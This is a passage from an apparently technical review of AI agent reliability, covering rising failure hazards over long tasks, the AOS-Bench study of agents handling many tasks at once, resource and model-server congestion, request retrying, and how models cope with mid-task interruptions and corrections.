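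|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 4 hours |
| Constant | 1 | 2 hours |
| Rising | 2 | 1 hour 25 minutes |

A length below two hours at every point on the curve is evidence against a constant or falling hazard, even if the hazard doesn't have a Weibull form.

Zhao cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, which makes a similar comparison for four runs. The task length at which all four succeed half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, so this points to a rising hazard, with a k of about 1.6.

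This method still compares different tasks, so it relies on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first part of a long task is as easy as a short task of the same length. This may well be false for real work. A bug that takes four hours to fix is often in a larger program than one that takes half an hour, so the agent has more code to read from the start.

Results recorded only at the end of each task usually can't reveal such a difference. Suppose an agent completes 87% of short tasks and 30% of tasks twice as long. It might get through the first half of 87% of the long tasks and then face a much higher risk of failure. Or the long tasks might be harder throughout, so that it gets through the first half of only 60% of them. The final success rate is 30% in both cases. Zhao proves that whenever greater length makes a task's early steps harder and never easier, some model in which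 length doesn't affect those steps fits the end results equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to check the work partway through.

### Testing the same steps in a longer task

Zhao did this in four experiments and fixed the main tests in advance. Each experiment used 100 new problems and ran each version of a problem eight times. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplied the current value by the next entry in the first list, then added the next entry in the second. If the starting number is 2 and the lists begin with 3 and 1, the first value is 7. Every value stayed between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic didn't get harder. Each short problem was the first half of a longer one.

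In the first experiment, when the task had 24 steps, Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, got them all right in 697 of 800 runs (87%). When the task had 48 steps, it got the same first 24 right in only 573 of 800 runs (72%). It did worse on those steps in the longer version for 65 of the 100 problems, better for 17 and equally well for 18. Accuracy also fell in all the other experiments.

| Experiment | Model | Steps compared | Task lengths | Loss in the longer task (95% interval) |
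|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| 2, same settings as experiment 1 | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| 2, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| 3 | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| 4 | gpt-oss-20b | First 48 | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

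The loss was not spread evenly over the shared steps. With the recommended settings in the second experiment, Qwen3-8B was equally accurate on the first six steps in both versions. On steps 19 to 24, it failed 1.8% of the time when the task ended there and 13.4% of the time when the task continued to step 48. (Both figures count only runs that were still correct at step 18.)

A longer task has longer lists to read and also asks for more values. To separate the effects of these two differences, Zhao added versions with the sentence "output only the first 24 values", or the first 48 for gpt-oss-20b. The model could then receive the long lists without having to do the extra steps. Three changes turn the short task into the long one: adding this sentence, lengthening the lists, and removing the sentence so that the model has to produce all the values. The table shows how many points the score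 fell after each change, with a minus sign for a rise.

| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Add the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Double the length of the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Remove the sentence and ask for twice as many values | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists account for the whole loss, and asking for more values had little or no effect. In the second experiment, the loss from asking for more values was 3.7 points, which is within the margin of error. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists account for about half the loss and the extra values for about a third. Some of that third comes from runs that gave no readable answer (69 of 800 at 96 steps), which Zhao counted as failures. Even if all 69 had been right on the first 48 steps, the total loss would still be at least 22.8 points.

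The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, compared with the tens of thousands in most tests of long contexts. The extra entries are harder to ignore than irrelevant essays, because the model has to find its place in the lists at every step. The model wrote about 40% more when the lists were longer, so the errors could come from looking up entries or from the longer reasoning.

These experiments also give the most direct evidence that the hazard can rise within a run. If it doesn't rise, a model that gets through the first 24 steps with probability p should get through all 48 with probability at least p². Qwen3-8B's success rate on all 48 steps was 50 to 63 percentage points below that minimum, and gpt-oss-20b's on 96 steps was 13 points below the corresponding minimum. This comparison doesn't need the prefix assumption because it measures success at two stages of the same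 runs. It shows that the hazard was higher in the second half for at least some problems, though not necessarily for most.

Self-conditioning is an unlikely cause. The measure stops at the first wrong value, so the model has no earlier wrong answers to imitate. Shrinking reasoning also fits poorly, since Qwen3-8B wrote more tokens per step in the longer task (195) than in the shorter one (144).

The later steps were not harder in themselves. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its failure rate in each block of six steps was 1.4% to 4.6%, about the same as on the first 24 steps of a short task. A fresh start can remove the added risk, but only if someone can supply a correct intermediate result. The new task had shorter lists and left out the model's earlier reasoning, so it isn't clear which of these changes helped.

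Both models are small, and the task is artificial and involves no tools. The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how often it fails in the kind of work that METR tests.

### What METR's own runs suggest

Zhao also applied the repeated-run method to two public releases of METR's data, an earlier one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. Across more than 600 combinations of model and analysis method, no 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1, so there was no clear sign of a falling hazard. These results do not rule out a falling hazard, because many of the intervals were wide enough to include both a hazard that falls and one that does not.

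There is evidence of a rising hazard only for the stronger models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table shows how many of these models had an interval for k entirely above 1.

| | Earlier release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Comparing only runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

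Runs launched together may share a technical fault, which makes them succeed or fail together more often than they otherwise would. This agreement would look like a rising hazard in the analysis. Comparing runs from different batches guards against this error. The results in the earlier release hold up well against this problem. In the newer release, the apparent rise disappears when the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times. It also disappears for all six models that Zhao could analyse using only tasks with estimated times. Smaller samples give less precise results, but the typical k also moved closer to 1 in both groups, so the apparent rise may depend on how the two kinds of task are combined.

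Even the stronger results depend on the prefix assumption. Without it, a k above 1 could mean only that a task's difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs for it. Zhao's arithmetic experiments suggest that this could exaggerate k considerably. In one of them, a related method put k at 7.5 when it used only the end results and at 4.2 when it used points within the runs.

An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao describes, also used METR's repeated runs and found values of k above 1. It acknowledges that such data can't test its assumption about difficulty. Khanal and colleagues' attempt to predict success on long tasks from success on short ones has the same weakness. METR's data therefore no longer support the claim that the hazard falls, and they give some support to a rising hazard in stronger models. To settle the question, a benchmark would have to record at fixed points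 whether each run is still correct, and include tasks that begin with the same steps but differ in length.

### A study that reports accelerating failure

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) records individual steps and concludes that the risk of failure rises within a run. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Three of its four tasks give the model a series of operations, such as updating account balances. In the fourth, the agent follows a hidden chain by using a tool to inspect one point at a time. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third.

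This fall is not evidence of a rising hazard if the averages include steps after an agent's first mistake, as they appear to. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from an error. Suppose an agent has a constant 10% chance of going wrong at each of nine steps and never recovers. Its average accuracy will be 81% over the first three steps and 43% over the last three, because more runs will have already failed by then. That is a larger fall than the one Mittal found, even though the hazard is constant.

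The results for tasks of different lengths give the claim better support. Qwen2.5-72B followed the hidden chain successfully in every run of two or four steps, 87% of runs of eight steps and 13% of runs of 16. If the risk of failure at each step were constant, a success rate of 87% at eight steps would imply about 76% at 16. However, judging by the reported percentages, there were probably only about 15 runs at each length. Comparing lengths also requires the prefix assumption, and a longer chain may be harder to follow from the start. Some failures came from output that the software couldn't read, and such output was more common in longer tasks.

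Other results in the study point towards a constant hazard. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve with a constant chance of success per step fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop. But the study didn't test any other curves, such as one with a gradually rising hazard.

Mittal also projects the results to other task lengths, and these projections show how pooling can mislead. The average success rate per step was 61%, which would give a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but the projected chance is 42%, and it falls only to 24% at 100 steps. No single success rate per step can produce both projections. They probably average over models and tasks with very different reliability, so the few combinations that almost never fail account for most of the projected success on long tasks, just as easy tasks dominate the later hours in the example above.

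Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context, because success fell more steeply with task length when the model saw a shortened history. But shortening the history also removed some of the agent's own earlier work, which may have caused the steeper fall. Zhao's experiments separate the two factors more cleanly because they lengthened the input while asking for the same number of values. For those two models, the longer input hurt performance at least as much as the extra steps did.

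Mittal has released the raw runs, so other researchers could calculate the hazard directly. At each step, they would need to count only the runs that were still correct, separately for each model and task.

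## Several tasks arriving at once

An agent can do every step of one job correctly and still fail a user who gave it three. While the developer's assistant waits for the build, it could categorise products or look into the bug. If it only waits, those jobs finish late or never start, but if it starts everything at once, the build and the bug's tests compete for the same processor and memory. This load differs from several tasks in a single prompt because each job can have its own session and context.

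Normally a person makes these decisions by opening a session for each job. AOS-Bench measures how well agents make them.

### How AOS-Bench works

Zhu and colleagues assembled ten workloads of 10 tasks and five workloads of 20, mostly from existing command-line benchmarks. One task is to train a text classifier, and another is to search data for gravitational waves. Each run goes as follows:

1. A program called the dispatcher releases the tasks over 20 minutes (for 10 tasks) or an hour (for 20). The agent can't see a task before its release and doesn't know how many are coming.
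2. The agent asks the dispatcher what is available and claims a task when it decides to take it on. It can do the work itself or hand it to subagents, and it can have several tasks open at once.
3. All the work happens on one machine with four processor cores and 8 GiB of memory. The agent has 150 minutes for 10 tasks and four hours for 20.
4. At the end, test programs check the files that the agent has left behind. All tasks count equally, including those the agent never claimed, and some tests give partial credit.

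Each agent also did every task alone, with the whole machine to itself and up to 90 minutes per task. The score is an average per task, so any drop when tasks arrive together is a loss beyond what the agent already loses on the same tasks alone.

| | 10 tasks: alone | Together | Change | 20 tasks: alone | Together | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5% | 79.7% | −1.8 | 75.5% | 62.5% | −13.0 |
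| Kimi-K3 | 74.3% | 68.1% | −6.3 | 65.3% | 46.0% | −19.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 85.3% | 70.9% | −14.5 | 71.0% | 52.9% | −18.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.9% | 53.9% | −21.1 | 60.1% | 44.4% | −15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5% | 54.4% | −25.1 | 58.1% | 35.4% | −22.7 |

(Changes are in points, calculated before rounding.)

An agent's success on single tasks poorly predicts its success when ten arrive at once. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 score within 0.6 points of each other when they do the tasks one at a time, but when the tasks arrive together, Kimi-K3 completes 68% of the work and GLM-5.3 completes 54%. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 also do worse with ten tasks at once than with one, but their drops are small enough to be due to chance.

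A flaw in the benchmark also makes the losses with ten tasks look larger than they are. Five of the ten workloads contain two tasks that must each leave an answer in the same file, and the tests run only at the end, when the file holds only one answer. No agent passed both tasks in any of 75 runs. Zhu and colleagues calculate that this lowered scores by at least 3.9 to 6.4 points, depending on the system. Without the flaw, Claude Opus 5 would probably have done at least as well with ten tasks together as with each one alone. The 20-task workloads contain no such pair.

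### Tasks that agents never took on

With 20 tasks, most of the loss came from tasks that the agents never claimed, did not finish within the time limit, or completed only after using too much memory.

| | Points lost in total | Points lost on such tasks | Tasks never claimed | Claimed but not reported done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.0 | 7.3 | 0% | 19% |
| Kimi-K3 | 19.3 | 16.4 | 15% | 17% |
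| GPT-5.6-sol | 18.1 | 20.4 | 30% | 14% |
| GLM-5.3 | 15.7 | 19.4 | 25% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.7 | 25.6 | 48% | 8% |

For three systems, the second figure is larger than the first because the tasks they completed scored better than the same tasks did when run alone. Most of Claude Opus 5's remaining loss came from tasks it reported as failed.

The small loss on tasks completed normally, at most 1.3 points, probably understates how much the quality of the work suffered. When an attempt goes badly, the agent often doesn't finish, so the completed tasks are mostly the attempts that went well. The scores for tasks done alone include the bad attempts too. Shared files may also have raised the scores of tasks that arrived together. All five systems scored zero on writing an interpreter for a small programming language when they did it alone, but 13% to 40% when it arrived with other tasks,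 perhaps because another task had left useful files behind.

The exception is GPT-5.6-sol with ten tasks, which lost 6.8 points on tasks it had completed. The overwritten answer files could account for much of this loss, because the agent had finished the tasks those answers belonged to.

The systems differed greatly in how many tasks they had open at once. When given 20 tasks, Claude Opus 5 claimed all of them in every run, and the most it had open at once ranged from 6 to 19. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never claimed all 20 and never had more than three open. Its median wait before claiming a task was an hour and 44 minutes, compared with nine minutes for Claude Opus 5.

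GLM-5.3 claimed all 20 tasks in nine of its 15 runs. In the other six it claimed between 5 and 10 and worked on only one or two at a time. On one workload it claimed 20, 8 and 8 tasks in three runs with identical inputs. In the six runs where it claimed fewer tasks, it issued between 145 and 281 shell commands but used the tool for taking on tasks only 12 to 17 times. It mentioned compaction in its final message in two of these runs, so a full context may have contributed, though Zhu and colleagues did not establish a cause. The nine full runs scored 50.8% on average and the other six 34.8%. If all 15 had averaged 50.8%, GLM-5.3's loss would have been about 9 points instead of 16.

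Working on one task at a time hurts results so much partly because of the time limit. GLM-5.3 took 12 hours to do the 20 tasks separately, but had only four hours when they arrived together. GPT-5.6-sol took just over four hours to do them separately, so it could nearly finish them one at a time within the limit. The results therefore depend on the speed of the service that runs each model as well as on the agent's decisions. A longer limit would probably reduce some of the losses.

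Some of the loss could also come from haste that the prompt encourages. When tasks arrive together, the agent's prompt includes an instruction to complete "as many tasks as possible, as fast as possible", whereas an agent doing a task alone receives only the task.

### One task, two tasks or the agent's own choice

Zhu and colleagues tested whether better scheduling would help by changing how GLM-5.3 took on work while keeping the model, tasks and machine the same. In two versions, a simple program started tasks in order of arrival and allowed either one or two unfinished tasks at a time. In the other two, the agent managed the work itself, either as before or with a written guide to using resources and taking on tasks.

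| | 10 tasks: score | Claimed | 20 tasks: score | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 39.5% | 52% | 28.6% | 30% |
| Two at a time | 56.6% | 80% | 42.8% | 54% |
| Agent decides | 53.9% | 76% | 44.4% | 76% |
| Agent decides, with guide | 60.2% | 81% | 39.2% | 86% |

A fixed limit of two, which requires no judgement, did about as well as the agent's own management. With 20 tasks, the agent left nearly half unclaimed under this limit but earned more credit for each task it claimed. The guide led the agent to claim more of the 20 tasks, but its score fell by five points. Tests confirmed 77% of the tasks it reported complete under the guide, compared with 87% under the limit of two. With only five workloads of this size, a difference of a few points between policies could be chance, but working on one task at a time was clearly worse.

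Zhu and colleagues did not test fixed limits above two. The processor was mostly idle under every policy, so a limit of three or four might do better until memory runs out. The results also don't show whether a limit of two would suit Claude Opus 5, which had at least six tasks open at its busiest in every run and left none unclaimed.

Giving the one-at-a-time policy ten hours instead of four raised its score only from 28.6% to about 33%. This is surprising because ten hours is most of the 12 that GLM-5.3 had needed to do all the tasks separately. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the extra six hours helped so little.

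Taking on work faster can also lower an agent's score. When the dispatcher released all 20 tasks at the start, GLM-5.3 claimed them after a median of about five minutes instead of 20 minutes, but its score fell from 44.4% to 29.9%. It exceeded the memory allowance in 7 of 15 runs, compared with 2 when the tasks arrived gradually. Part of the drop therefore comes from the rule that work completed after an overrun scores zero. A real machine might have killed one process and let the rest continue, or killed the agent itself.

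Memory use depended heavily on the tasks. Across the five systems, runs with 20 gradually released tasks produced 12 memory overruns, half of them from a single workload. That workload contains a task that needs about 5 GiB on its own, which leaves little room for others. To avoid an overrun, an agent would have to recognise such a task before starting others alongside it.

### Different outcomes from the same workload

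Zhu and colleagues also ran one 30-task workload three times on each system, with a six-hour limit. Kimi-K3 completed 30, 6 and 30 tasks. It claimed all the tasks in the first and third runs but worked on one at a time in the second. Its average of 22 tasks is not typical of any of the three runs, and a user who had seen only the first would have had no reason to expect the second.

Claude Opus 5 completed 88 of its 90 tasks over the three runs. GPT-5.6-sol completed 74 and never had more than two tasks open, so an agent that works quickly doesn't need to work on many tasks at once. GLM-5.3 completed 11 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 5. Both worked on one task at a time, and each had scored 63.6% when given each task on its own. These results come from a single workload, so they can't show how often such drops occur.

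### More work per minute

A user may still be better off handing over all the tasks together, because the agent finishes sooner. Zhu and colleagues compare the rates at which an agent delivers correct work with the ratio

(score together / score alone) × (total time alone / time together).

For GLM-5.3 with 20 tasks, this ratio is (44.4 / 60.1) × (722 / 218), or about 2.5. The model kept 74% of its score but used less than a third of the time. Every system had a ratio above 1. With ten tasks, the ratios ranged from 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 2.2 for Kimi-K3. With 20 tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's ratio was only 1.04 because it was already fast when working through the tasks separately.

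The ratio doesn't penalize an agent for skipping the slowest and hardest tasks, which take up much of the time when it has to attempt everything. This makes the ratio useful to someone who wants as many tasks as possible done by the evening, but the unfinished tasks matter more to someone who needs all 20.

The tasks in AOS-Bench have no deadlines, don't depend on each other and are all equally valuable. The dispatcher also hands them out in order of arrival, so the agent can't choose an urgent bug fix over a routine report, as a good human assistant would. The benchmark therefore can't test whether an agent would prioritize urgent work. Comparisons between systems also need some caution, because Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6-sol could search the web and the other three could not.

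### Keeping track while results are pending

An agent can lose track of what it is waiting for even with only two or three tasks. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 mostly older models two or three tasks at once and delayed the result of each tool call, so that the model could work on another task while it waited. Common mistakes were continuing a task before the result it needed had returned, neglecting a task, and mixing up tools.

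The best model, GPT-4.1, completed every task in only 38% of cases, but most of this low figure can be explained by the fact that one failed task fails the whole case. The model got 67% of the individual tasks right. If failures were independent and half the cases had two tasks and half had three, it would complete every task in 0.67² = 45% of the first group and 0.67³ = 30% of the second, or about 38% overall. The main problem is therefore the failure rate on individual tasks. Comparing it with the failure rate when the same tasks are done alone would show how much of it comes from handling several at once.

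The timing of results also affects current models. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents, which succeeded in 26.0% of tasks on average when subagents' results arrived one by one during the work, and in 29.7% when the results arrived in one batch.

### When the machine slows down

Agents can manage their own work well and still slow each other down. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), Choi, Park and colleagues raised the rate of requests to one 24-core machine from 0.5 to 6 per second and measured how much longer each request took. They replayed recorded model outputs so that only the tools' speed could change. The experiment therefore measures delay and can't show whether load makes the agents' decisions worse.

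| Type of task | Increase in time per request | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a local document index (HotpotQA) | 13.1 times | Processor |
| Writing functions that use code libraries (BigCodeBench) | 6.4 times | Disk |
| Fixing bugs in software projects (SWE-bench) | 2.4 times | Processor |
| Answering science questions by web search (QASC) | 1.04 times | Little slowdown |
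| Solving programming puzzles (APPS) | No noticeable change | None |

Web search hardly slows down because the agent spends most of its time waiting for remote services, and many requests can wait at once. Searching a local index keeps a processor core busy, so additional requests soon have to share the cores.

The remedies also depend on the task. Choi and colleagues limited the number of tools running at once to the number of processor cores. This made HotpotQA 3.2 times faster but SWE-bench 2.8 times slower, because SWE-bench commands lost more time queueing than they gained from less competition. On a mixed workload with six cores, they moved one core from web search to HotpotQA and applied the limit only to HotpotQA. Average time per request fell by 32%, even though web search became 28% slower.

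A faster model can make congestion worse. On SWE-bench with two cores, the tools hit their processor limit 78% of the time at the model's normal speed, but only 41% of the time when its responses took three times as long, because slower responses spread out the tool calls. Once the machine is the bottleneck, paying for a faster model saves less time than a user might expect.

A machine running several agents may run out of memory long before it runs out of processing power. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 144 coding tasks and found that agents used no more than 13% of one core on average. Memory use was usually about 185 MB but jumped when a tool ran, often for only a second or two. In the most extreme case, it averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. If each agent needs a reserve of 2 to 4 GB for its peaks, a machine with 128 GB can hold only 32 to 64 agents,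 even though most of that memory is unused at any moment.

Reserving less memory risks a crash, which does more harm to an agent than to most software. If the operating system kills an agent's process, the agent loses the context it has built up, and a new attempt may take a different route. Zheng and colleagues tried slowing down low-priority agents when memory ran short. They replayed the memory use of three agents that together needed 1,233 MB on a machine with a limit of 1,100 MB. The system killed one of the three without the slowdown, but all three finished with it, and the high-priority agent took only 2.8% longer. This was a small test with recorded traces, and slowing agents down helps only if they don't all need their peak memory for long.

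These shortages also affect benchmark scores. Terminal-Bench, which supplied many of the AOS-Bench tasks, recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0 so that the limits wouldn't influence the results. A developer who runs the same agent on a busy laptop can't count on having enough time, processing power or memory for each task.

### When the model server slows down

Many agents may also share a server that runs the model. At every step, an agent resends its whole conversation, nearly all of which the server has already processed. The server keeps a processed copy in a cache to avoid repeating that work. When there are too many conversations to fit in the cache, the server drops some of them and has to process them again from the beginning.

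Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, showed that a brief rush of sessions can leave a server slow long afterward. They ran an open model on two graphics processors and replayed recorded agent sessions, with 3.3 new sessions arriving per minute, then doubled that rate for ten minutes. The typical wait for the first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about 60, and the server was still slow an hour after arrivals returned to normal. Its goodput, the number of sessions served successfully, was 88% lower for sessions that arrived in that hour. When they increased arrivals by only a third, the server recovered within 20 minutes.

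Little's law, a basic result about queues, explains why the slowdown can sustain itself:

N = λT,

where N is the average number of active sessions, λ is the rate at which new ones arrive and T is how long each lasts. The server began with 42 active sessions, which at 3.3 arrivals per minute means that each lasted about 13 minutes. If slower responses double that to 26 minutes, the number of active sessions also doubles, to about 84, without any increase in arrivals. Those sessions need more cache, so the server drops more conversations, responses become slower still, and sessions last even longer.

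To confirm this explanation, Lu and colleagues created another rush with short sessions and ended them all when the rush was over. Service recovered within two minutes. When they let the sessions finish normally, the server stayed slow even after the last one ended, because ordinary sessions had piled up in the meantime. A large provider may have enough spare capacity to prevent this, so the size of the effect applies only to this setup. But a company that runs its own model may need to do more than wait for a rush to pass.

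Limiting the number of active agents can prevent the problem. *CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the limit automatically, using a method that computers use to avoid overloading the internet. Its controller lets in two more agents when the cache has plenty of room. When the cache is filling up and the server keeps reprocessing conversations, the controller halves the number allowed. With 256 agents on eight graphics processors, this cut the time to finish all the work from 1,480 seconds to 362.

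On two graphics processors, the work finished 1.5 to 2.9 times faster with the adjustable limit than with fixed limits of 30 to 128 agents. This doesn't conflict with AOS-Bench, where a fixed limit of two did about as well as GLM-5.3's own management, because the alternative there was a language model's judgement rather than a program that reacts to measurements of the server. Nobody has yet tried such a program on AOS-Bench. It would need careful tuning, because some thresholds made the eight-processor run slower than having no limit at all.

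### Retrying failed requests

Most developers send requests to a model provider instead of running their own model, and the provider rejects requests if too many arrive at once. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe starting 11 coding agents that shared one account. Three agents failed because of dropped connections or server errors, after using about 45,000 tokens each. Agyemang and colleagues believe that all 11 would have succeeded if the agents had started five seconds apart.

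HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the provider. It limits how many requests are in progress, slows down when errors or delays increase, and lets urgent tasks go first. When a request fails for a temporary reason, HiveMind waits and tries again, so the only effect on the agent is a delay. In tests with a simulated provider and at least ten simulated agents, 73% to 100% of the agents failed without HiveMind, and 0% to 18% failed with it.

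Retrying turned out to matter most. Agyemang and colleagues switched off parts of the program in a test with 11 agents:

| | Agents that failed |
|---|---|
| All parts on | 0 of 11 |
| No limit on simultaneous requests | 0 of 11 |
| No slowing down after errors or delays | 1 of 11 |
| No retrying | 7 of 11 |
| Only the limit on simultaneous requests | 9 of 11 |

The limit alone helps little because one dropped connection still makes an agent fail. These counts are rough, since two of the 11 agents failed in the main test of the same scenario with everything switched on.

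The simulation also exaggerates the danger. It was meant to reproduce the original incident, but eight of its 11 agents failed without HiveMind, compared with three in the real incident. The simulated agents gave up at their first error, while many real programs retry automatically. Agyemang and colleagues argue that separate retries would all arrive together and overload the provider again, but they did not test this. They also tested HiveMind with a small real model on two kinds of local server. One agent failed in an early run because the server disconnected. After they made HiveMind retry after disconnections, no agent failed with or without HiveMind. How much HiveMind would help with a commercial provider is therefore unknown.

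Retrying still wastes less than losing a long session, and it needs no change to the agent. But it protects only the connection to the model, so two agents that write to the same file can still overwrite each other's work, as happened to the answer files in AOS-Bench.

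## Interruptions and changed instructions

An agent's instructions can also change while it is working. When the developer replaces the sales file halfway through, some of the finished work becomes wrong and the assistant has to work out which part, whereas a new task could wait in a queue.

The harness controls when the agent sees such a message. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a message normally joins the context once the running tool calls finish, and the agent carries on with its work. The user can also stop the agent, which discards the rest of its current turn. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to stop it only when it crosses a boundary, such as writing outside a permitted folder.

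### What each kind of message requires

Suppose someone asks an agent to order their sister a blue kettle, gift-wrapped, for less than $60. The agent has put a $45 kettle in the basket and applied a voucher that takes $5 off orders over $40. Four kinds of message could arrive at this point.

| Message | Keep | Discard | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demand to answer now ("What have you found?") | The results so far | Steps there is no time for | Nothing |
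| A correction ("Make it the toaster instead") | Everything the correction doesn't affect | Plans and conclusions based on the old instruction | Actions that are now wrong |
| An unrelated request ("When does the post office close?") | The order and the point the agent has reached | Nothing | Nothing |
| A pause ("Wait until I'm back") | The order and the point the agent has reached | Facts that may have changed, such as the price | Nothing, unless an action stopped halfway |

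The correction demands the most. If the toaster costs $38, the agent has to:

1. Remove the kettle from the basket and add the toaster.
2. Keep the sister's address, the gift wrapping and the $60 limit, which the user didn't repeat but still wants.
3. Check the voucher again. The toaster is below the $40 minimum, so the total is $38 and not $33.

An agent that adds the toaster but forgets to remove the kettle would order both for $78. The shop would accept the order, and the voucher would still work, so only a check against the $60 limit would reveal the mistake. If the agent had already paid when the message arrived, changing the basket would have no effect, and the agent would have to cancel the order or ask the user what to do.

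### Being told to answer now

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models partway through their reasoning. They let a model solve a problem in full, then cut its reasoning off between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted a message and let the model continue from there. The problems came from three sets of maths questions and one set of programming tasks. Nearly all the models were open, such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, because commercial providers don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning.

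In the strictest version, the inserted text ended the model's reasoning, so it had to answer at once. Accuracy was generally lower the earlier this happened. But on hard problems, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which Wu and colleagues call leakage. Some answers were ten times their usual length, and in programming tasks the extra reasoning appeared as comments in the code. The user therefore still has to wait, and a developer who counts only reasoning tokens will underestimate the cost.

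A milder message asked the model to hurry but let it continue reasoning. This did little harm on easy problems. On the hardest maths problems (from AIME) and the programming tasks, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues call it panic when a model stops reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining context. In one case, GPT-OSS had to find the chance that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that they had won some prize. It had already worked out that 115 of the 210 draws won a prize and one won the grand prize, so the answer was 1/115. After the request to hurry, it divided 1/210 by 115/210 and wrote 1/105.

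GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of AIME runs when the request came 30% of the way through its reasoning, and in 4.6% when it came at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20B version.

### Corrections in the middle of reasoning

To test how models handle corrections, Wu and colleagues altered each problem and later sent a message that restored the original. In one problem, for example, they changed two sides of a triangle from 10 units to 8. Accuracy fell by up to 60% compared with giving the model the right problem from the start, and the losses were largest when the correction came late.

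When the correction came 30% of the way through, roughly 80% of these errors involved what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model questioned whether the correction was genuine, or noted it and kept working on the old problem. GPT-OSS-20B rarely did this.

The way the correction arrived probably explains part of the problem. It appeared between two tags in the middle of the model's reasoning, with only a general warning that updates might come. When Wu and colleagues added a few sentences in the model's voice, saying that the update came from the user and that the reasoning had to change, the losses disappeared on the two easier maths sets and shrank on the other problems. Closing the reasoning and sending the correction as an ordinary user message worked slightly less well, but still better than the bare insertion. The 60% figure is therefore a worst case, and a harness can avoid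 much of the loss by making clear where a message comes from.

Continuing also took less reasoning than starting again. With the added sentences, GPT-OSS used at most 110% of its original reasoning on the programming tasks, even for late corrections. Starting over at the 90% point would bring the total to about 190%.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the best commercial models. Wu and colleagues tried to imitate the experiment with GPT-5.4-Mini by turning off its internal reasoning and having it reason in its answer instead. The model showed all three failures, but it was much weaker in this mode than in normal use.

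### Corrections on working websites

A maths problem exists only as text, whereas an agent on a website may also have to undo its actions. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, introduced InterruptBench to test this. It uses 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request and wrote a later message to fix it, in one of three ways:

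- Addition: the first request leaves out a detail, and the message supplies it.
- Revision: the first request contains a mistake, and the message corrects it.
- Retraction: the first request has an extra condition, and the message removes it.

The message arrived 60% of the way through the actions that the agent would have taken on the first request. The website stayed as the agent had left it, and the agent succeeded if it satisfied the final request. The table shows success rates calculated from Zou and colleagues' counts. The rates in brackets are for agents that never received the message. In the last column, three messages of mixed types arrived one after another.

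| | Addition | Revision | Retraction | Three messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) | 42% (5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) | 41% (4%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) | 39% (5%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) | 21% (5%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) | 24% (4%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) | 14% (3%) |

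These results don't show how much harm an interruption does, because no agent received the complete request at the start. Claude Opus 4.5 might have succeeded on about 55% of the tasks without an interruption. The figures in brackets show only that agents used the new information. Zou and colleagues tried to make every message essential, but in the retraction tasks agents often succeeded without the message, so many of the extra conditions made no difference to the answer.

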